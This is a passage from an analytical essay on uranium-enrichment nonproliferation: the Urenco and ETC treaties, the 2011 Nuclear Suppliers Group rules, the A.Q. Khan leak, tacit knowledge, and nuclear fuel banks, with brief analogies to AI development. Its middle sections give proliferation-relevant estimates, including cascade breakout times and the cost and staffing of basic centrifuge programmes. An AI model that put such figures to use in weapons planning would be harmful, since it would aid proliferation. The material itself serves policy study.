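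Areva never built the Idaho plant, but the Treaty of Paris covers any later American plant that either company builds with ETC's centrifuges. Even if the treaty ends, its main protections continue for as long as any of the technology or material remains in the United States.

### Two competitors with one supplier

Areva bought half of ETC because it wanted to replace its old diffusion plant with centrifuges. The four governments set the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007). The treaty creates a Quadripartite Committee, which votes by the same rules as Urenco's Joint Committee but has France as a fourth member.

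The committee decides whether centrifuge technology may leave the four countries. It must also approve changes in the control of ETC and the sites of its factories. Unlike the Joint Committee, it has no vote on exports of enriched uranium. The United States hosts one of the sealed plants but has no seat on either committee.

Buying half of ETC did not entitle Areva to the centrifuge designs. Article VII requires the governments to ensure that shareholders, including Urenco, get no classified information because of their shares. French citizens can see classified information if they have a clearance and need it for their work, so a French engineer at ETC might have access to information that Areva's managers could not see.

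France therefore got more than Eurodif's foreign partners did, but less than Urenco's founders gave one another. It has a veto over who else receives the technology, and Areva is entitled to as many centrifuges as it certifies it needs. In return, France had to accept permanent IAEA safeguards on any plant using the machines, although nuclear-weapon states do not normally have to accept inspection. It also had to ensure that such a plant would not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons.

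The arrangement created a commercial problem too, because Urenco and Areva compete for the same customers. Each had reason to worry that ETC would supply better machines to the other or let the other learn about its business. The treaty bars ETC from discriminating between customers or plants in the four countries. According to Urenco, the European Commission also required both companies to remain competitors in enrichment and to prevent commercially sensitive information about their plants from passing between them through ETC.

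The Treaty of Paris separates them further. ETC can't show data from an American plant to French citizens if it would be new to Areva, or to British, Dutch or German citizens if it would be new to Urenco. ETC may therefore have to withhold data from some of its own employees because of their citizenship. That is a crude way to stop a leak, since a French engineer at ETC may never have worked for Areva.

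### Seven years of negotiation over exports

These treaties bind only the countries that signed them. The wider export rules come from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporters formed after India's nuclear test in 1974. Its 1978 guidelines urged members to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, but set few specific conditions.

In 2004 President George W. Bush, alarmed by the smuggling of centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group ban sales of the technology to any country that did not already have enrichment plants. According to *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011), almost every other member objected. The United States gave up the ban in 2008, and the group drafted a list of conditions instead. Members did not agree on the list until June 2011, because all of them had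 to consent and several thought they might want to enrich uranium themselves one day.

Turkey objected to conditions that depended on a supplier's judgement. Under the 2008 draft, suppliers would have considered a region's stability and whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting a plant. The group removed both conditions, but the final text lets each supplier consider "any relevant factors". Hibbs concluded that the change made no difference in substance.

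The longest argument was about the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. The 2008 draft required buyers to have one. South Africa objected because the protocol is voluntary. Argentina and Brazil had not signed one, and Brazil's defence ministry was against it. To accommodate them, the draft accepted a regional inspection system as an alternative. The two countries already had a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites.

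Other members and IAEA officials disliked this solution because ABACC could not replace the protocol as a means of looking for undeclared activities, and an exemption would make it harder to persuade other countries to sign. The final compromise was deliberately vague. A buyer should have a protocol in force or, "pending this", apply suitable safeguards, which may include a regional system. The text sets no deadline, and Brazil takes it to mean that no protocol is necessary. South Africa was the last to agree, at the group's meeting in the Netherlands in June 2011.

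Areva, as a seller, also had an interest in the outcome. Its director of strategy had suggested a study of the deadlock, and the company helped fund it. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick 2011) appeared a month before the agreement. McGoldrick, a former American negotiator, found that very few countries without enrichment or reprocessing had shown real interest in acquiring them soon.

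### What a buyer has to accept

The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reprints the guidelines, whose official number is INFCIRC/254, Part 1. Paragraph 6 tells suppliers not to authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer's country meets all of these conditions:

- It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
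- It has no unresolved serious breach of its IAEA safeguards agreement.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, makes safeguards permanent and covers any transfer to a third country.
- It has promised the supplier to protect the plant to agreed security standards.
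- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and follows the main safety conventions.

The compromise on the Additional Protocol applies in addition to these. Suppliers must also consult the rest of the group before a transfer begins, and should encourage the buyer to accept a multinational plant instead of a national one.

Under paragraph 7, which covers enrichment, suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20%. They should also try to design the plant to prevent this "to the greatest extent practicable".

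The same paragraph contains the black-box rule, which applies to any technology that had enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, including the gas centrifuge. Suppliers should avoid handing over the know-how for designing and making the machines, and should seek terms that "do not permit or enable replication". They can share what the buyer needs for licensing, safe installation and operation. Companies from several countries may develop a newer method together, but the black-box rule or an equivalent has to apply before they deploy a prototype.

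An exception that protects Urenco allows partners in a joint enrichment company to share the technology with one another if they agree to do so under their usual procedures. A country that joined such a company as a partner could therefore receive the designs, while a country that bought a plant from it should receive only sealed machines. Under the guidelines, the existing partners decide whether a newcomer may join them or only buy a plant.

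### Objections, and the missing sales

Hibbs pointed out that the guidelines go well beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many developing countries had already objected that the group's restrictions contradicted Article IV. Some negotiators thought Iran might respond by giving its own enrichment technology to another country, perhaps Egypt. To address the Article IV objection, paragraph 7 includes a promise that its special terms won't take away the rights of countries that satisfy paragraph 6. But a qualifying country still gets a plant it can't copy, and suppliers can still refuse to sell to it for their own reasons.

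Indian media accused the group of breaking its word. In 2008 it had allowed its members to trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty, but the new rules required treaty membership. Hibbs rejected the accusation because the 2008 decision had expressly left enrichment sales subject to paragraphs 6 and 7. IDSA's *India, ENR and NSG*, a brief from an Indian research institute, argued that the rules should not affect India's civil nuclear programme. It also advised India not to join the group, even if invited, unless the group changed the rules.

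The choice between the two versions mattered little in practice. The United States, Russia and France had no plans to sell India enrichment technology under either one. Since 1978, the group's members had transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology only a few times, mostly to countries that already had it.

No supplier appears to have sold an enrichment plant to a newcomer under the 2011 rules. This is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because suppliers were already unwilling to sell and few countries wanted to buy. McGoldrick, quoted in a Belfer Center press release, called the new guideline "an important step forward". Its main effect so far may be to make it harder for a future seller to offer easier terms than its competitors.

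The two plants with the best-documented black-box terms are a weak test of those terms because they are in the United States and France. Both countries are nuclear-weapon states that could enrich uranium long before they bought ETC's machines, so neither needed to copy a European centrifuge to make a bomb. Nobody knows how well the seals would stop a government that did need to.

### Seizure, conversion and learning by running the plant

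Sealing a centrifuge does not reduce what it can produce. The pipes that connect the centrifuges are outside the seals, so a host country that seized the plant could switch it to making bomb material without opening any centrifuges.

Enriching 4% reactor fuel into enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 1,800 SWU. One cascade of the size Urenco is building in New Mexico, with a capacity of 87,500 SWU a year, could produce that amount in about eight days, or in about two days if it started with uranium at 20%, the guidelines' limit. These are minimums, because converting the plant would take extra time and cascades designed for reactor fuel are less efficient at higher enrichments.

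The 20% limit is therefore most useful for showing that a host has broken its promise. An inspector who finds uranium enriched above 20% does not have to prove what it was for. But a host could keep the promise for years while stockpiling uranium just below the limit, with nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb already done. A 5% limit would leave more of that work to do and still allow the fuel that most reactors use.

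The black box gives the supplier some power after a seizure, because the host could not replace centrifuges as they failed, and the plant's capacity would shrink. But this would do little to stop a government that wanted only a few bombs, as with a founder that left Urenco.

Running the plant also teaches the host's staff how to handle uranium hexafluoride, how a cascade behaves and what a fault looks like, even if they never see inside a machine. The Treaty of Paris protects Operations Technology because this knowledge is valuable. It would not enable them to make a rotor that survives at full speed, but it would help them run centrifuges obtained elsewhere. An AI developer that placed a model in sealed hardware abroad would likewise have to consider what the hardware's operators could learn from using the model.

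That knowledge would be most dangerous if the host used it to build a secret second plant. McGoldrick warned that inspectors and intelligence agencies struggle to find hidden centrifuge plants. The black-box rule makes a second plant harder to build, because the host would need another source for the machines or their designs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* states that no country with full safeguards and good standing at the IAEA has used declared plants to make material for weapons. This is true partly by definition, since a country caught doing so would lose its good standing. The report's more informative finding is that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology either secretly or before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed.

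Sealed machines and export licences control only sales that a government knows about. The centrifuge technology that smugglers sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea originally came from Dutch and German enrichment programmes, although neither country had exported it.

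## How centrifuge know-how left Urenco through people

The smuggled technology came mainly through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor from 1972 to 1975. He is the best-known carrier of centrifuge secrets but not the first, since Urenco's own machines descend from a design that former prisoners brought out of the Soviet Union.

### Gernot Zippe and the Soviet centrifuge

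After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on enrichment. They started from an unsuccessful American design. By 1953, they and their Soviet colleagues had turned it into the machine from which all modern centrifuges derive. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, tells this history in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014).

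The Soviet Union sent the prisoners home in 1956, and they remembered the principles of the centrifuge's design. In 1957 American intelligence learned about the design by interviewing one of them, West Germany hired two to build centrifuges, and Dutch designers learned the main ideas in a long conversation at a conference. The United States passed the technology to Britain in 1960. All three programmes that later merged into Urenco therefore drew on the Soviet machine.

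In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission brought one of the former prisoners, Gernot Zippe, to America to rebuild the centrifuge. Zippe wrote reports on the work, and by 1960 the US government had made them public. The commission treated its own centrifuge research as secret, but it doubted that the Soviet design would amount to much and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's reports.

The United States soon changed its mind about leaving centrifuge research unclassified and persuaded other Western countries to classify theirs, but Gernot Zippe's reports had already spread. Between about 1960 and 1979, new centrifuge programmes began in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of them worked from those reports.

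### Khan's job in Amsterdam

Khan worked for FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did work for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch industrial partner in Urenco. He therefore handled Urenco's secrets without being employed by Urenco or its Dutch partner.

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, shows how much access Khan had. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the partners planned to make at Almelo. He also spent several days in the part of the Almelo site known as the "brain box", and someone saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

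The file is inconsistent about Khan's clearance. According to one passage, he was cleared only for "restricted" papers and worked on secret ones because of a misunderstanding, but according to another, he was cleared up to "secret". Neither clearance would have been enough, because the three governments had agreed that a citizen of any other country could see confidential centrifuge information only with the Joint Committee's express consent. The British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament that nobody had sought this consent for Khan, according to Hansard (1979). A Dutch security officer later had to retire for failing to inform the committee.

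A rule already barred this kind of access, but it worked only if someone in the Netherlands noticed that it applied and told the partners. The people handling the paperwork also seem to have assumed that a security clearance was enough, although clearances were not designed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s, officials may not have thought of Pakistan as a country that wanted such weapons.

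The British file gives no grounds for believing that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan when he started work. India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have changed his intentions. If so, better vetting in 1972 would not have caught him, and only a later review could have.

### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan. In mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and more than once Veerman received the offer of a free ticket to Pakistan. The Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an official inquiry into how the state had treated him, reconstructs what he reported and to whom:

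| Date | What Veerman reported | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Suspicions about a foreign colleague, in two anonymous phone calls | A director's secretary at FDO's parent company |
| 1976 | Surprise that a foreigner was handling enrichment information, in a cautious remark during a car journey | Veerman's manager, who was on good terms with Khan |
| September 1976 | Detailed suspicions, after it became clear that Khan would not return | The parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service |
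| Mid-1977 | A letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret material | FDO's directors |

FDO removed Khan from centrifuge work in 1975, and he left for Pakistan around the end of that year. Veerman told the BVD in 1979 that someone at FDO had repeatedly asked him to hand over Khan's letter, saying it would be dangerous for the firm if the police got it and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused. In October 1977, a few months after he showed the letter to the directors, FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work. He lost his job in July 1978.

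Official bodies have disagreed about why Veerman was dismissed. The National Ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal had no direct connection with what he had told the BVD, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later concluded that his reports probably played a part. Whatever the reason, his colleagues at FDO would have seen that he lost his job after raising the alarm.

The Dutch authorities did not tell Britain and West Germany about the apparent breach until 1979, long after it happened, although the treaty required them to report it. They had also not told the Joint Committee that Khan had gone to Pakistan. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after allegations had appeared in the press, and the committee received interim findings that June.

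Lamont said in December that the Dutch had still not given a satisfactory reason for the delay. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had raised the case, suspected they were embarrassed. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, gave a different explanation thirty years later. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he told Dutch radio that American intelligence had preferred to let Khan go and follow him. If that is true, the Dutch government knew about Khan early and chose not to stop him. But this is one politician's recollection, and the court records that might have helped test it are missing.

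A Dutch court convicted Khan of espionage in his absence in November 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). By 2005 the criminal file had disappeared, and the Dutch archive inspectorate could not tell whether someone had destroyed it under the normal rules or borrowed it and never returned it.

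### Drawings, suppliers and former colleagues

According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the investigators behind the Dutch government's public report of 1980 could not prove that Khan had deliberately kept secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but they found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained secrets through him.

People had long assumed that Khan copied three centrifuge models, the CNOR, SNOR and G-2, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. A secret Dutch report of July 1979 recorded that he had also had access to the 4-M, a more advanced machine still under development, but the version that parliament received in 1980 left this out. The government released the fuller report in December 2005, at parliament's request, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair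 (1979)*.

Khan also knew which companies could make the parts. In 1976 the Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie supplied Pakistan with 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. The Dutch government's report mentioned the tubes but did not name the company. A law student at Tilburg later identified it, according to an American cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*. Khan visited the factory. He could keep travelling to the Netherlands because the seriousness of his actions did not become known until 1979.

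Pakistan also bought inverters, which supply electricity at the high frequencies that centrifuge motors need, and Britain did not control their export until November 1978. Dalyell argued that the British authorities might have worked out sooner why Pakistan wanted them if the Dutch had passed on what they knew. This is plausible, and if he was right, the silence between the partners did more harm than the original lapse in Amsterdam. The drawings were gone by the end of 1975, but Pakistan still had to buy the parts, and for three years Britain had no particular reason to stop it from buying inverters.

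Khan filled gaps in his knowledge by writing to people he had worked with. After he returned to Pakistan, he and his intermediaries asked staff of Urenco and its contractors for more centrifuge information.

### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Pakistan built its first nuclear bombs with uranium enriched in centrifuges, and in 1981 its president named the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta after Khan. One of its machines, the P-1, resembles the 4-M in parts. Smugglers sold the P-1 to at least Iran and Libya.

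In February 2004 Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1986 and 1993, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. His government put him under house arrest, which kept American and IAEA investigators from questioning him, so the confession is a weak source for the dates. The trade probably lasted longer, because smugglers were still selling enrichment technology when Mohamed ElBaradei proposed multinational control in 2003. Kemp writes that Khan also offered the technology to Iraq and Syria and may have passed some to China. Kemp also reports that Canadian, Dutch, Swiss, British and especially German engineers helped Pakistan and some of its customers.

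Khan's customers did not always get what they needed. Kemp describes Khan's drawings as incomplete even for Pakistan. They lacked key manufacturing specifications for an advanced centrifuge that was difficult to make. Pakistan's engineers had to compromise so much that their version performed worse than the simple machines other countries usually developed on their own. Khan then supplied the same troublesome design to his customers.

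Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Michael Dennis, a historian of science, doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), he compares the deal to Libya's earlier purchases of sophisticated Western weapons that its own forces couldn't operate.

Dealing with Khan also made a secret programme easier to find. American intelligence on Libya's nuclear work was disproportionately about its purchases from him, with little about its work at home. By contrast, China had basic centrifuges before any dealings with Khan, and American analysts remained unsure about them for almost two decades.

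### German specialists in Iraq

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret. In the late 1980s, former centrifuge specialists from German industry advised its programme. Kemp considers Iraq and South Africa the only two cases in which foreign assistance was both technically sound and early enough to bring forward a useful centrifuge capability. Experienced German engineers provided the help in both cases.

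An engineer who has built centrifuges can look at a failed rotor and suggest what to change, while a buyer of Khan's drawings had to work that out by trial and error. Iraq's advisers had trained in a country whose commercial centrifuge work belonged to the Urenco partnership, so the knowledge again leaked through people the treaty's security rules had once covered.

Even so, Iraq had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. It had bought vacuum furnaces, high-speed cameras and other specialised equipment, and was also trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, which slowed both enrichment and weapon design. A handful of foreign advisers could speed up one part of the programme but could not staff the rest.

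### How much tacit knowledge protects

Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully write down and mostly learn by practice, like riding a bicycle. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two researchers who study how technology develops, argued in 1995 that making nuclear weapons depends on it. If they are right, stolen documents are much less useful than they seem, and a country that stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons would gradually lose the ability to make them.

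Part of their evidence is that the first bomb designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer's colleagues planned the Los Alamos laboratory for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. The physics was well understood, but casting explosives without bubbles, machining plutonium and timing the detonators all took months of experiment.

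Later programmes had to repeat much of this work even when they already knew the results. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it. The British took five, although more than twenty of their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Pakistan reportedly received a tested bomb design from China and then needed several years to master the explosive system. An American official compared this to having a recipe and still failing to make the cake on the first attempt.

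Few people have this kind of skill. Dennis reports that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 capable designers at the height of the Cold War. If such a group retired without training successors, the next generation would have to relearn the work. But MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can forget that a bomb is possible, and that computers and commercial equipment now do some of the work that once required skill.

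*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) draws nearly the opposite conclusion about centrifuges, arguing that almost any state could now build the basic type without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. Kemp's evidence is the history of twenty countries that acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with simple machines, and fourteen developed these to a level suitable for making weapons without foreign help. On average, a programme took 25 months to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production, with a typical spread of 11 months either way.

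The teams were tiny next to those that built bombs:

| Programme | Starting point | Staff | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centrifuge, from 1960 | Zippe's work and reports | At most 15 technical staff | About 15 months to a design ready for mass production |
| British centrifuge, from 1960 | American technology | At most 15 technical staff | About 15 months to a design ready for mass production |
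| Australian centrifuge, from 1965 | Published research | At most 6 people | Almost 6 years to a working cascade |
| Soviet bomb, from 1945 | Fuchs's description | Many times the 70 people first requested | 4 years |
| British bomb, from 1947 | Veterans of Los Alamos | More than 1,000 on weapons work by 1952 | 5 years |

The American and British engineers had almost no previous knowledge of centrifuges and used ordinary metalworking tools. The British ran their first machines with hi-fi amplifiers and hired unskilled workers, including milkmen, to make parts for a pilot plant. Kemp estimates that about 5,000 basic centrifuges could produce 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. A few dozen workers making 20 centrifuges a day could build that many in a year. The centrifuges would cost less than $10 million in total, based on the price a German company charged in 1959, adjusted for inflation.

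The American and British cases are weaker evidence of independent development than they look. Zippe had rebuilt the Soviet machine in the United States before the American programme began, and the British received American technology. The six years Australia took may be a better guide to how long a small group needs without such help, although its team was so small that more engineers might have halved the time.

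The larger problem with Kemp's average is that all twenty countries succeeded, so it shows how long a successful programme takes but gives little indication of how often programmes fail. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 had definitely failed, and blamed rulers who undermined the professionalism of their own scientists. Kemp accepts that a state might be unable to organise the work. A country with fifteen good engineers can therefore still fail, for reasons that have little to do with secrets.

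Most of the disagreement between Kemp and MacKenzie and Spinardi arises because they are writing about different tasks. MacKenzie and Spinardi write mainly about designing a bomb, and they acknowledge that the historical record doesn't clearly separate this from producing the material for it. Kemp writes about producing that material with the simplest machine that will work. Pakistan's is the one centrifuge programme that both sides could cite, and Kemp's account of it supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, because Pakistan struggled to copy an advanced European machine from incomplete drawings. Tacit knowledge seems to protect advanced centrifuges fairly well but basic ones hardly at all.

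Making a bomb takes far less enrichment than fuelling a power station. If 5,000 basic centrifuges produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, each delivers only about 1 SWU a year, compared with 40 to 100 for a European centrifuge. One large reactor needs 140,000 SWU a year, so fuelling it would take about 140,000 basic centrifuges. Nobody could sell reactor fuel profitably that way, but a government that wanted a bomb would not need to make a profit. The skills inside Urenco therefore do more to protect its market than to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

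Dennis takes a position between the two, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but is unlikely to stop it. The delay leaves time for diplomacy or sanctions, but only if somebody notices the programme. Centrifuge plants are hard to notice because they are small and use little power. The United States missed the Soviet Union's for 34 years.

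Kemp's argument suggests asking how capable an AI system has to be before it is dangerous. Rivals who lack a leading developer's know-how might be unable to match its best model but still able to build a weaker one that could do serious harm.

### Whether a national programme would have leaked too

Joint ownership allowed Khan to take more. He saw the German designs because the partners wanted to make a German centrifuge in the Netherlands and needed someone to translate the papers. A purely Dutch programme would not have exposed German secrets through a subcontractor in Amsterdam. West Germany depended on Dutch employers, vetting and security services to protect its technology, and could not check any of them from day to day.

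It is harder to show that joint ownership caused the leak. FDO was a Dutch firm working for a Dutch company, so it would probably have employed Khan on a national project too, and he would still have seen the Dutch models. Centrifuge technology has also spread from national programmes in other ways. The Soviet Union sent home the men who had helped design its centrifuge, and the United States published Zippe's reports. Fuchs, on the other hand, leaked secrets from a shared project, where he belonged to the British team. There are too few cases to say whether shared programmes leak more often than national ones.

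The partnership also provided a safeguard that a national programme would have lacked. If the Dutch had asked the Joint Committee about Khan, British and German officials could each have refused. The Dutch did not ask, so the British and Germans did not know there was anything to veto. After newspapers broke the story, British and German pressure in the committee pushed the Dutch to investigate thoroughly.

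A shared project needs a way for partners to learn about a problem without relying on the government it would embarrass. At Urenco, the country responsible for a breach also had to report it. Veerman warned his employers and the BVD, the Dutch security service, but had no channel to the British or West German governments.

### What changed afterwards

In June 1979 the three governments told Urenco to review its security. In September the Joint Committee decided that the existing rules were adequate in principle but that the partners had to apply them properly. It strengthened monitoring and asked each country's security authorities to report to it regularly. The governments also studied some detailed improvements, which they kept secret.

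This was a sensible reading of the Khan case, since the rule he got around would have been enough if anyone had followed it. But each country still carried out the rules itself, and the new reports came from national authorities describing their own performance. Lamont could assure Parliament that Britain was fully observing the procedures, but for the Netherlands he could only pass on a Dutch promise that everything possible was being done.

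Britain also widened its export controls in February and March 1979 to cover parts for inverters and equipment for making centrifuge components. Some other supplier countries added inverters to their own control lists. These controls made it harder to repeat Khan's purchases, though Lamont noted that companies could still export general-purpose goods that needed no licence.

The reorganisation of Urenco further limited access to the designs, although the partners had commercial reasons for it. Once the centrifuges arrived sealed, fewer translators and subcontractors had a reason to handle the designs. Under the later treaties on sealed plants, a security clearance alone is not enough for access.

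These measures do not restrain someone who has already left. A company can lock up its drawings and search bags at the gate, but a retired engineer keeps the experience of making a centrifuge work. The German specialists went to Iraq less than ten years after the Joint Committee tightened its monitoring. Prosecution might deter such people, and a decent job at home might keep them from looking for foreign clients, but the committee's votes on exports could not stop them from going abroad.

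## Fuel banks, guaranteed supply and states that still wanted their own plants

Secrecy and export controls slow a government that has already decided to enrich uranium. Governments offer guaranteed supply to discourage others from making that decision, because a country that can always buy fuel has one less reason to build a plant. Between 2009 and 2011 the IAEA's board approved three such guarantees, and the United States set up a fourth on its own.

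### From request to delivery

The best-known fuel bank is the IAEA LEU Bank, a store of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan leases the building to the agency for one euro a year, according to the Arms Control Association (2015).

In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to start the fuel bank. The pledge required governments to give another $100 million and the IAEA's board to approve the plan. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010) lists the other donors as the United States ($50 million), the European Union ($32 million), Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates ($10 million each) and Norway ($5 million). The Nuclear Threat Initiative set a two-year deadline for meeting these conditions, but extended it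 three times before the board voted in December 2010. The uranium arrived in October and December 2019, thirteen years after the pledge.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to just under 5%, of which about 61 tonnes is uranium. The IAEA planned for it to supply one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three annual reloads. Enriching that much from natural uranium takes roughly 430,000 SWU, or about eleven weeks of capacity at Urenco's new extension in New Mexico. The bank could therefore help one country with one or two reactors through a crisis, but not a country with a large fleet.

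The IAEA describes how a country would get the uranium:

1. The country loses its normal supply in exceptional circumstances and can't replace it on the market or through another government.
2. It applies to the IAEA's director general. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency's latest report must have found no diversion of its declared material, and the board must not be considering any safeguards problem there.
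3. The director general decides whether the country qualifies, and keeps the board informed.
4. The country signs a supply agreement. It may use the uranium only for power-reactor fuel, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on.
5. It pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
6. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, which leave by train for a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel.

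The last two steps are harder than they look. Uranium is likely to be expensive in a crisis that leads a buyer to request it, and the buyer has to pay the full replacement cost. The buyer also has to find a factory willing to make the fuel. Fuel designs differ from reactor to reactor, and according to Nikitin, the World Nuclear Association warned in 2006 that stockpiling all of them could be costly. If the same government controls both the enrichment and the fuel factory, a customer it cuts off loses both, and the bank replaces only the enriched uranium.

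Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the uranium also has to cross another country to reach most customers. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia for this purpose, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*.

A country with an enrichment plant could turn the bank's contents into material for more than 100 bombs. Kazakhstan has no such plant, which makes it a safer place for the bank. The rule against further enrichment deals with the same danger after delivery.

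The Ulba plant's operator reported that no country had requested uranium from the bank since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank may still have succeeded, because its main purpose was to reassure countries, and its planners expected them to need it rarely.

### The Russian, American and British guarantees

The other three guarantees depend more heavily on a single government.

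| Guarantee | What backs it | Who decides | What the customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | 90 tonnes in Kazakhstan, about one full core | The IAEA's director general | The cost of restocking |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk | 120 tonnes, about two full cores | The director general, who then asks Russia to release it | The market price |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes, about six reloads | The US government | A price based on market indices |
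| British guarantee | No stock, only a promise not to block a contract | The supplier's government, within agreed limits | The price in its existing contract |

The estimates of reactor loads are rough and come from different sources. The Russian reserve, for example, weighs a third more than the IAEA's, and some of its uranium is enriched to only 2%.

Russia pays for storing and inspecting its reserve, whose uranium was worth about $250 million in 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If a country qualifies, Russia sends the uranium to St Petersburg and transfers it to the IAEA, which passes it to the buyer. Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* quotes a Russian ambassador as assuring that nobody could interfere with the director general's decision. But Russia still holds the uranium and runs the trains that carry it. Ukraine voted for the reserve in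 2009, and in 2023 it imposed sanctions on the enrichment centre at the same site.

Contractors created the American reserve by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium from the military stockpile to reactor grade. Both American power companies and foreign buyers can use it, but foreign buyers have to go through an American supplier, obtain export licences and accept American conditions, including permanent safeguards. Congress has since told the Energy Department to expand the reserve, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Nuclear Fuel Security Initiative*. Because the United States keeps full control, the reserve can protect a customer if Russia, for instance, cuts off supply, but not if the United States does.

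Britain's idea, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance, is an agreement between the supplier's government, the customer's government and the IAEA. The supplier's government promises not to interrupt an existing enrichment contract, so the scheme doesn't need a uranium stockpile. In a stand-by version, a second supplier commits to take over if the original one can't deliver for non-commercial reasons, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear fuel assurance*.

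The exceptions weaken the promise considerably. The model agreement, printed in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), lets the supplier stop exports where its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it. Those standards include the supplier's own legislation, and the agreement does not fix them at the date of signing. A parliament could pass a new sanctions law and suspend the licence without breaking the agreement. The supplier could then ask for the return of uranium it had already delivered, so the customer might lose its stock as well as its next shipment. The agreement lasts up to three years, while a reactor can run for sixty. It does not provide for a court or compulsory arbitration.

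Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, still sees a political benefit. If the IAEA has certified that a customer is keeping its commitments, a supplier that refuses to deliver can be accused of acting for political reasons. That could deter a government that cares about its reputation as an exporter, but it would matter much less to one already openly hostile to the customer.

### A guarantee without a promise in return

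Early versions of the fuel bank would have required customers to give up enrichment. Developing countries objected on the same Article IV grounds as before, and the final version dropped the requirement. The plan that went to the board in 2010 stated that a country could draw on the bank and still build or expand its own enrichment plant, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

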